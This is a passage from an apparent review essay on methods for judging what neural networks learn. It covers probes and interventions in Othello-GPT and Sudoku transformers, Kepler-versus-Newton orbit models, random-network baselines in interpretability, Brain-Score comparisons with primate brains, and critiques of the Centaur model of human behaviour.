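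Theoretical work gives a reason to expect such variation. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses very simple networks in which each input number passes through its own pair of weights. What these networks learn from fine-tuning depends on the size of their initial weights as well as on pretraining. In some regimes, pretraining has no effect on the solution. If fine-tuning a large network ever works this way, the inductive bias probe gives no information about what that network had stored.

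The same stored weights can also support more than one inductive bias. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught Meta's Llama 3 to sort pairs of numbers into two classes with meaningless names, either by fine-tuning it or by putting examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Both methods reached similar accuracy, but putting the examples in the prompt biased the model more strongly towards classifying pairs by which number was larger, even when the true rule was different.

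The scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, even when the method is held fixed. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples for the Othello transformer from 10 to 500, its same-state score fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its different-state score rose from 0.36 to 0.85. A stored model of the board would not change with the number of examples used to test for it.

Vafa and colleagues can reply that they meant to test fine-tuning as well as what a network stores. They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a prediction function, because people use such models mainly by adapting them to new tasks. The failure of fine-tuning matters to anyone who hopes to adapt an orbit network to calculate forces, even if a linear probe could have extracted the forces beforehand. The frozen probe is also easier to pass, because the researchers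 choose the quantity and train the probe on its true values. The two results are compatible because the network's activations contained information about force, but fine-tuning did not make good use of it.

### Ellipses as a world model

Kepler's description is true of the orbits in these experiments, because Newton's law implies that a single planet under the gravity of one heavy star moves in an ellipse. In his blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), Liu argues that world models are not unique and that the ellipse-fitting transformer has one. People can predict where a thrown ball will land without solving Newton's equations, probably by extending its curve. The abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* is less even-handed and calls Newton's version the "veridical" world model.

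For the data of Vafa and colleagues, it is not even clear that Newton's law is closer to the process that produced them. Their program found each planet's path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives the position on an ellipse at any given time. The equation follows from Newton's law, but a program that solves it has no need to calculate a force. A network that reproduced the program's own steps would therefore be Keplerian, and could still fail a test for Newtonian forces. (Liu and colleagues did generate their orbits from the force, step by step.)

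The ellipse model can still be incomplete. In *Physics 2* (2026), Liu trained a transformer on circular motion. Its predictions stayed roughly on the right circle, but after a while they began to jump from one part of the circle to another. Liu suggests that the network had learned that the radius stays constant but could not maintain the motion. Such a network would have only part of Kepler's model, which also specifies how fast a planet moves at each point of its orbit.

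Kepler's and Newton's models make different predictions when something disturbs the orbit. If a collision suddenly changes a planet's velocity, two positions after the collision are enough to calculate the rest of the new orbit from the force, but a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions will mix the old orbit with the new one. With three bodies of similar mass, the paths are generally not ellipses and can be chaotic. Liu therefore suggests training on more varied systems, where fitting ellipses would no longer give a low loss.

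By the same standard, the short-context network is not fully Newtonian either. It learned to calculate the pull of one star, whose mass never varied in training. If that star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape. The network would still predict a circle, because its two input positions would not show that the mass had changed.

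## Reading internal structure with probes and interventions

The studies of taxi routes and orbits used probes because outputs alone could not show what the networks had learned. But a probe is also a trained predictor, and researchers judge it by its accuracy on held-out activations. We cannot tell from its score how it gets its answers, just as we cannot from the network's score. A probe may read a quantity that the network has computed, or it may compute the quantity from other information. For example, a linear probe can compute the force on a planet from three successive positions.

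Evidence from inside a network therefore comes in several strengths. Going down the table, each finding excludes one more explanation.

| Finding | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the quantity from held-out activations | The activations carry no information about it |
| The probe does much worse when the labels are random | The probe has merely memorised which label goes with which input |
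| Changing the encoded quantity changes the output as predicted | The network encodes the quantity but does not use it |
| An account of every step correctly predicts the effect of changing each one | The network reaches the same output in some other way |

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a model's activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, a probe trained to predict parts of speech might score well by recognising each word and memorising its usual part of speech, even if the language model had learned no grammar.

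Hewitt and Liang measure this with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in all sentences. For the sentence "Bears fish for fish", the two tasks might look like this:

| | Bears | fish | for | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | noun | verb | preposition | noun |
| Control label | preposition | verb | noun | verb |

They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

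A probe that reads only the word's identity must give the same answer for both occurrences of "fish". It can get all four control labels right but at most three of the parts of speech, so its selectivity is 75 − 100 = −25 points. A probe that reads only the part of speech can get all four parts of speech right, but it must give "bears" and the last "fish" the same control label. It therefore gets at most three control labels right, and its selectivity is 100 − 75 = 25 points.

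Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language network from 2018. They also probed untrained layers placed on top of ELMo's word vectors.

| Activations | Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Second layer | One hidden layer | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |
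| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Untrained layers | One hidden layer | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |

The more flexible probe is barely more accurate on parts of speech, but it learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on the first layer from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Accuracy is also nearly the same on trained and untrained layers. Probes on the second layer are slightly less accurate than probes on the first but more selective, perhaps because individual words are harder to recognise there. Accuracy and selectivity therefore give opposite rankings of how well the two layers represent parts of speech.

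*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like natural language, because a word such as "love" is always a noun or always a verb in them, and the best possible solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. This made it the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how much the activations help to compress the labels, and reports that this does not require tuning the probe as selectivity does.

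A control task also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, on average by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

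### The board in Othello-GPT

A network with random weights is a useful baseline for the probes of Othello-GPT's board because its activations still contain some information about the moves. The probe for that network was wrong on 26.2% of tiles, whereas always guessing "empty" would be wrong on 47%.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 games between human players. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the version trained on random games. The best probe for its board state was wrong on 9.4% of tiles, compared with 1.7% for the random-game version. The version that predicted better also had a board state that probes could recover more accurately, but it was trained on far more games.

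All these results came from probes with a hidden layer. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for a random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes were much more accurate when the Othello discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", according to whose turn it was, instead of "black" and "white". At the best layer, a linear probe got 99.6% of tiles right with the new labels, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe with the old ones.

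The difference follows from simple algebra. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m and t have the same sign. A linear probe for colour needs numbers a, b and c such that am + bt is above c for black discs and below c for white ones. For the two kinds of black disc, this requires a + b > c and −a − b > c, and adding these gives 0 > 2c. For white discs it requires a − b < c and b − a < c, which gives 0 < 2c, so no c works for both colours. A network can therefore encode m and t perfectly while a linear probe for colour fails.

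Both groups also edited the encoded board to test whether the network uses it. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step in the later layers as well as the middle ones, because a later layer would otherwise restore information about the old board. They tested 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight top-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out.

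| Edit | Average errors after the edit | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable positions (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable positions (Li and colleagues) | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.02 | 2.73 |

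Each wrong move counts twice, once as an inclusion and once as an omission, so 0.12 errors per position means about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The unreachable positions are the best evidence, since they cannot have appeared in any training game. Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler edit, adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at each layer, and it worked at least as well. These results, like those from the edits to the taxi network's position, are hard to explain unless the later layers use the encoded state.

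### How Othello-GPT finds legal moves

A full account of the steps must explain how the network computes the board and how it gets from the board to the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues have a good account of how it computes which tiles are empty. Each token represents the tile just played, and a tile never becomes empty again. Attention in the first layer copies the earlier moves to the current position, and a tile counts as empty if it is not among them. A probe could tell empty tiles from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% immediately after it. Some of the attention components attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" code.

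Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network completes the board before applying the rules. They found the earliest layer at which a probe got all 64 tiles right, and the earliest at which the network's top-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones. In the first half of the game, the board generally came first. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves increasingly often came first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses simpler rules late in the game, when most of the tiles are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. But editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network apparently runs more than one procedure at once.

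In 2024, the researcher jylin04 and others reported that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules instead of a single computation of the board. The edits still show that the network uses an encoded board, however it arrives at one. But the finding undermines the inference from "the network encodes the board" to "the network has learned the rules of Othello", because a large collection of local rules could be right in almost every random game and still fail in unusual positions that those local rules don't cover.

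Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model's top-ranked next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. But when the models had to produce two moves at a time, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models pretrained on ordinary text mostly did no better than copies trained from scratch, and often did worse.

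Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which may pick up accidental correlations and do not reveal how a network arranges its information as a whole, so they looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. They report that the models' encodings are very similar, and that the models can identify board positions with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies. That seems doubtful, because the comparison used each model's last layer, which has to encode the probabilities of the next move. Models that predict the same moves should agree there to some extent whether or not they track the board. Unlike the edits, a comparison of activations also cannot show that a model uses what it shares with another.

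### Rows, columns and boxes

A study of Sudoku also shows that results depend heavily on what the researchers ask. In Sudoku, the player fills a 9-by-9 grid so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears once in every row, every column and each of nine 3-by-3 boxes. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps a program took to solve 2.7 million puzzles. The transformer correctly completed 97.5% of held-out grids.

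In the middle layers of a network trained on Sudoku, 243 probes detected perfectly whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box. A separate set of 81 linear probes, trained to identify the digit in each cell, was right at most 80% of the time. From those 81 probes alone, one might have concluded that the network keeps only a rough record of the grid.

Probes for the digits still possible in each empty cell were perfect too, so the network does have information about cells. It seems to assemble that information from rows, columns and boxes. A digit is possible in an empty cell exactly when it is absent from the cell's row, column and box, so a linear probe only has to add three yes-or-no values and check that the total is zero. Those values don't determine which digit a cell contains, because an empty cell can also have a 5 in its row, column and box.

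The directions these probes found support this interpretation. If each cell's direction for "5 is possible here" is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for its row, column and box, then the directions for two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if the cells share one of the three, and 2/3 if they share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33 and 0.65 in the sixth layer, and almost zero for cells that share none.

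Whether a digit is already in a row is a simple function of the clues, so a probe might detect it even in a network that had not learned to use it. The edits are therefore more important evidence than the probe. Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 puzzles in which the network was about to place a digit, and changed its activations to indicate that the digit was already in that cell's row, column and box. In the fourth layer, this lowered the logit of the planned move by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and the network switched to a different move in more than 99% of cases. About 73% of the new moves were legal on the real grid, so the edit had not simply disrupted the computation.

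For the commonest kind of forced move, where only one digit is possible in a cell, the study comes close to a full account of the steps:

1. Attention in the middle layers collects the digits in particular rows, columns and boxes and lowers the logits of moves that would repeat them. When Kniazev and Fijalkow disabled three of these attention components, illegal moves in the component's own region became more likely, but not those in another region.
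2. By the last layer, the correct digit ranks first among the nine for its cell 98.8% of the time.
3. A set of 91 neurons in the last layer, one or two for each of the 81 cells, detects that only one digit is possible there. Each raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by about the same amount, so the digit already in the lead wins. Disabling a cell's neurons lowered the probability of the correct move by 0.59 on average and hardly affected another forced move in the same puzzle.

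This account covers only one kind of move in one network, and the edits to the encoded rows, columns and boxes all used the same procedure.

The study also shows that probes can themselves generalise poorly. Probes trained on the grid as it stood before the first move became less and less accurate as the network filled it in, until they were almost always wrong about at least one row, column or box. The network's encoding had not changed, and the probes still ranked "present" above "absent" almost perfectly, but their cut-offs suited grids with many empty cells. A probe's errors under distribution shift can therefore be mistaken for a fault in the network.

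### Structure that a model learns and does not use

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "deployable" in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and "inert" if researchers can decode it but the model does not use it. Under Yetman's conditions, an inert pattern would not count as a representation.

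Their experiments build on a finding by other researchers, who assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave a language model a long prompt listing the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares. Without any further training, the model's activations gradually took on the shape of the grid, with the vectors for neighbouring words moving closer together.

Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four open models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, and then tried to get the models to use the grid. When a model could continue the walk directly, it reliably chose a neighbouring word. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, it did much worse, although its activations matched the grid equally well. A model can succeed at the first task without the grid, by repeating a word that followed the current one earlier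 in the list. The worse performance on the second task might reflect trouble with delayed copying rather than trouble using the grid.

A harder test avoids this problem. After the walk, the model saw examples of a rule such as "name the word two squares down" and had to apply it to a new word. Copying would not help, since the walk never jumped two squares. The open models did best on 4-by-4 grids, where they scored about 40%. When Lepori and colleagues gave the models each word's coordinates instead of a walk, some scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

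They conclude that the models' representations of the grid are largely inert. In their own measurements, however, the words' vectors matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than during the walk. The structure may therefore have faded before the task required it, rather than being present but unused. Editing the encoded grid would test more directly whether the models use it.

Models that reason in writing before they answer, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both since superseded), did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Finding a map in a model's activations is not enough to predict that the model can answer questions about the map.

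### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity was related to the task. The analysis tested many places separately, and 1,000 tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce about 50 false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and others, argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, since many of its methods will produce explanations even for networks that have learned nothing.

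The paper tests a copy of BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some correlations between the model's activations and whether each review was positive pass the usual test of significance, and a simple probe predicts whether the review was positive better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's success, which is real, because random layers preserve some information about which words were in the sentence.

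Other methods have the same weakness. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Heap and others report that they produce apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Sutter and others proved that existing methods for matching an algorithm to a network by intervention can, in general, find a match in a random network. Makelov and others showed that an edit can change a network's output by activating a route the network does not normally use. An edit with the predicted effect is therefore stronger evidence when it is simple, like adding vectors in Othello-GPT, than when it was found by a flexible search for that effect.

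### Tests against random networks

The paper's first remedy is to run the whole analysis again on networks with random weights. If B random networks give scores to compare with the trained network's, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 random networks and 1/2 with only one. These limits apply even when the gap is as large as in Othello-GPT, though few people would need a formal test to believe a gap of that size.

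*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better.
- **Locations of places in Pythia, a small language model.** The word vectors that enter the network already predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers on top of them lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference from the random networks was clearly significant.

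The results show that a probe can get much of the information about sentiment from the words alone, so comparing accuracy with guessing exaggerates what the network has computed. They do not show that BERT lacks this information. The third result similarly suggests that most of the "map" in this model comes from its word vectors, with a small but real contribution from later layers. The baseline kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest, and a different one, such as shuffled labels or a partly trained network, would test something different.

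The second remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network the explanation is supposed to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure mistakes. They can then score an explanation e by its expected error,

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where q is a question drawn from a stated distribution, such as "what would the output be if this neuron were set to zero?", and D measures how far apart the two answers are. This has the same form as generalisation error, with the explanation in the place of the model and the network in the place of the world. It also has the same weakness, since several explanations can have equally low error.

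In the paper's smallest example, a network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Setting either neuron to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to produce it. If researchers judge explanations only by such deletions, "A produces the output", "B produces the output" and "both do" all score perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation still leaves a tie between A and B. The tie breaks only when the researchers set A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters, and the same test on B rules out the explanation that only A matters.

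Language models contain backup routes of this kind, so disabling a component that matters may have no visible effect. The paper recommends asking a wider range of questions and reporting every surviving explanation with its uncertainty. It also points out that people who believe a network has one true algorithm have the greatest need for evidence that singles it out. The interventions to try are obvious in the two-neuron example, but finding ones that would separate the explanations is still an open problem in a large network, where a backup route may operate only for certain inputs.

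## Prediction of brains and human behaviour as evidence of shared mechanism

Neuroscientists use a kind of probe to compare networks with brains. They show the same pictures to a monkey and an image classifier, then fit a linear map that predicts the monkey's neural responses from the network's activations. If the map also predicts responses to new pictures, many take this as evidence that the two systems process images in similar ways. Some psychologists have drawn a similar conclusion from a language model that predicts people's choices in experiments.

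### From activations to neurons

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex well. IT is a late stage of the brain's system for recognising objects. According to *STSBench* (2026), later work found that the order of a network's layers matches the order of the brain's visual areas, with early layers predicting V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and later layers predicting V4 and IT.

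Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, turned this comparison into a public benchmark. The version described in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) averages four scores: for neurons in V4, for neurons in IT, for the timing of responses in IT, and for people's choices about which object a picture shows. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) sets out how the IT score works:

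1. The data are the responses of 168 recording sites in macaque IT to 3,200 pictures of objects. Researchers cross-validate over ten parts, each time fitting the map on 2,880 pictures and testing it on the other 320.
2. The map comes from partial least squares regression, which reduces the network's activations to 25 weighted combinations that vary closely with the neural responses and predicts each site from those.
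3. For each site, researchers correlate the predicted and actual responses to the test pictures. They take the median over the sites and average it over the ten parts.
4. They divide the result by the noise ceiling, which is 0.82 for these data.

The noise ceiling is necessary because a neuron responds slightly differently to each presentation of the same picture. Researchers estimate it by splitting the repeated presentations in half and correlating the responses across the two halves, as *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) explains. They then divide a model's median correlation by the ceiling, so if the ceiling is 0.82, a median correlation of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5 / 0.82, or 0.61.

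*Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) says that Brain-Score rates networks on "how similar they are to the primate's brain mechanisms". This is a claim about mechanism, but the neural scores measure prediction on held-out pictures. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (2023) gives a more cautious rationale for such benchmarks. A model that behaved indistinguishably from people would be a leading hypothesis for further experiments, and gaps in a model's predictions would show where to improve it.

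### Similar scores for different networks

If the score measured similarity of mechanism, networks with very different designs should get different scores. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared a range of architectures on Brain-Score's recordings and found that they scored almost the same after training. The standard deviation of scores across networks was 0.021 for area V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. Colin Conwell and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2021. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) found the same problem in another part of the brain, where regression scores for 141 motion-sensitive neurons barely differed between models.

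The exception was V1, where networks called VOneNets clearly outperformed the rest. Their designers had built in properties that experiments had found in V1. A more realistic design can therefore get a higher neural score, at least in an area that neuroscientists already understand fairly well.

The match between layers and visual areas is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because a model may not need the brain's hierarchy to predict the brain accurately. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested the interpretation that the hierarchy is necessary by training networks directly on brain scans of areas V1 to V4 instead of on a visual task. The networks learned representations that were not hierarchical.

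Networks with the same design can have different scores. *Traversing the solution space* took the network at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, which has 86 million weights, and changed the weights without changing the network's function. Its IT score changed, while its scores for V1, V2 and V4 stayed essentially the same. This is partly a strength of the benchmark, because the score depends on the network's internals and not only on its outputs. But it also shows that a network's architecture, objective and training data do not fully determine its score, which complicates attributing a high score to any of them.

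In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) offer an explanation for the similar scores. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions of activity in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that best matched human brain scans were those that nearly all the networks shared. Chen and Bonner could reduce each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain. On this account, networks and brains arrive at some of the same features because those features are useful to almost any system that processes natural images. The shared features are a real similarity, but they provide little evidence about whether networks and brains compute them in the same way.

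### Shape and texture

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that networks with little in common with biological vision can make good predictions, because the usual sets of photographs do not test which features produce the predictions.

Suppose a neuron responds only to an object's shape, a unit in a network responds only to its texture, and each property can be described by one number. In photographs the two properties are correlated, since things with fur tend to be shaped like animals. If that correlation is 0.9, a regression from the unit to the neuron will predict the neuron's responses to new photographs with a correlation of 0.9, even though the unit and the neuron respond to different properties. Cross-validation cannot reveal this difference because shape and texture are also correlated in the held-out photographs.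 But if an experimenter makes pictures in which shape and texture vary independently, the correlation between the predictions and the neuron's responses falls to zero.

This is the same problem as the watermark on the horse photographs, except that here it misleads researchers about how similar two systems are. The example is also realistic, since Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that standard networks tended to label a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant, while people called it a cat.

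A model's activations can align with brain activity even when the model and the brain receive different kinds of input. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, found that activity in people's visual cortex as they looked at scenes aligned with the activations of language models given only captions of those scenes. These models cannot share the brain's method of getting from light to objects, so the match is more likely because both encode what is in the scene.

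Comparisons can also give too much weight to some features. *Representation Biases* (2026) reports that networks tend to represent some features, such as simple ones, much more strongly than others. If a network uses a simple feature and a complex one, and the simple one accounts for most of the variation in its activity, a comparison with the brain will mostly reflect the simple one. The network could then get a good score even if it handled the complex feature differently from the brain.

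### Experiments that separate the properties

Bowers and colleagues propose as a remedy the standard method of experimental psychology, which is to change one property at a time and compare the effects on people and on models. They conclude that by this standard "current deep network models account for almost no findings reported in psychology".

*Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) supports part of this criticism. It compared 14 networks with human brain scans. The networks fully captured the brain's early-stage representations of real objects but not its later ones, and they fully captured neither for artificial objects. The same brain circuits process both kinds of object, so a good model of those circuits should work for both. Changing the networks' architecture or training made no real difference.

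In a response to commentaries on their article, Bowers and colleagues list basic facts about human vision that a model should explain. People see in sharp colour only within about 2 degrees, the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. They move their eyes about three times a second, yet seem to see a rich scene. They miss large changes in a scene and can hold only about four items in visual short-term memory.

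Defenders of the benchmark, including James DiCarlo, one of its creators, replied in a commentary that the critics had offered no alternative model and that Brain-Score was adding new comparisons with people. The first point is a fair defence of using networks as the best models available, but predicting better than other existing models does not establish that a network works like a brain. On the second point, the defenders concede a good deal to the critics if the new comparisons include experiments that separate one property from another.

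Another reply is that researchers can repair individual failures. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) reports that popular networks reacted to noisy pictures differently from people. The networks were unusually sensitive to noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel, and less affected by noise that was similar in neighbouring pixels. After training on noisy pictures, they matched people better and could predict how much noise people could tolerate in each picture. Extra training can make the outputs match without making the mechanism match, but here there was also some internal evidence, since the retrained networks corresponded better to brain scans.

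Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, think that researchers dispute which failures are repairable because they often do not know which human functions a model needs to reproduce. Without knowing this, they cannot agree on what would refute the model. For example, it is unclear whether a good model has to be subject to visual illusions.

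Controlled experiments can also mislead when a model passes them. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024) found that changing the energy of a stimulus had the same effects on networks as on people, but acknowledges that the similarity may come from the stimulus itself rather than from any mechanism inside the networks. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, note that a mechanism can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. They found that feedback connections might not be necessary for a visual reasoning task that others had thought required them, though this does not show that people solve the task without feedback.

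Two studies from 2026 rely on more than a good regression score. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) trained networks on brain scans and used their accuracy only to check that they were adequate models, because many different networks fit such data. It used other analyses to find out what the brain areas respond to. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, report that optimising a layered network predicts how IT cortex changes after monkeys train on objects. This is a harder test, since two systems can respond to the same properties of pictures but change differently when they learn.

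### Centaur

Centaur is the largest attempt to predict human behaviour with one model. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 psychological experiments into text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts, computing the loss only on the participants' responses. They trained only newly added weights, which numbered 0.15% of the model's original weights.

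Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants and compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 established cognitive and statistical models. They also tested it on experiments outside its training data. One was a new version of the two-step task, in which people choose between two spaceships that usually fly to different planets, then look for treasure there. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another experiment added a third option to a familiar gambling task. The table gives each model's average loss on people's responses.

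| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice the person made, and a loss of 0.56 to 57%. Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment. But the comparison favours Centaur, because it receives a participant's earlier choices in its prompt and can adjust to that person's habits. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately.

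Binz and colleagues also used regression to compare Centaur with the brain. In scans of 94 people performing the two-step task, Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's. In scans of people reading sentences, the improvement was barely detectable (a difference in correlation of 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013). The internal variables of a conventional cognitive model did much worse on the two-step scans, which Binz and colleagues attribute to the greater expressivity of Centaur's representations. Rich activity that tracks many aspects of the task therefore scores better in the regression, whether or not the brain produces its activity in the same way.

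Binz and colleagues call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition", but they do not claim that it is a theory of cognition and describe translating it into a unified theory as the next step. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that even the name is a category error, because Centaur proposes no cognitive mechanisms and the same method could model any behavioural data, including non-human data. On this view, Centaur is on the way to being a unified model of behaviour, but not of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces the human mix of strategies in the two-step task, but calls this a functional match.

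### Predictions without the task

A person's next choice depends partly on habits that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A rule that always assigns repetition a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. The rule's loss is also lower than the cognitive models' average of 0.56, although the rule contains no information about rewards, spaceships or anything else in the experiment.

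Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They varied the task information and the choice history separately. Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models even without task information, but it did worse than them on other tasks when it received no choice history. Changing the story to magic carpets cannot rule out this shortcut, because it leaves the sequential patterns in people's choices much the same.

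Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They changed the prompt in three ways:

- **No instructions.** They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks.
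- **Choices only.** They removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks.

With the instructions removed or replaced, Centaur also beat Llama on two of the four tasks. The researchers conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

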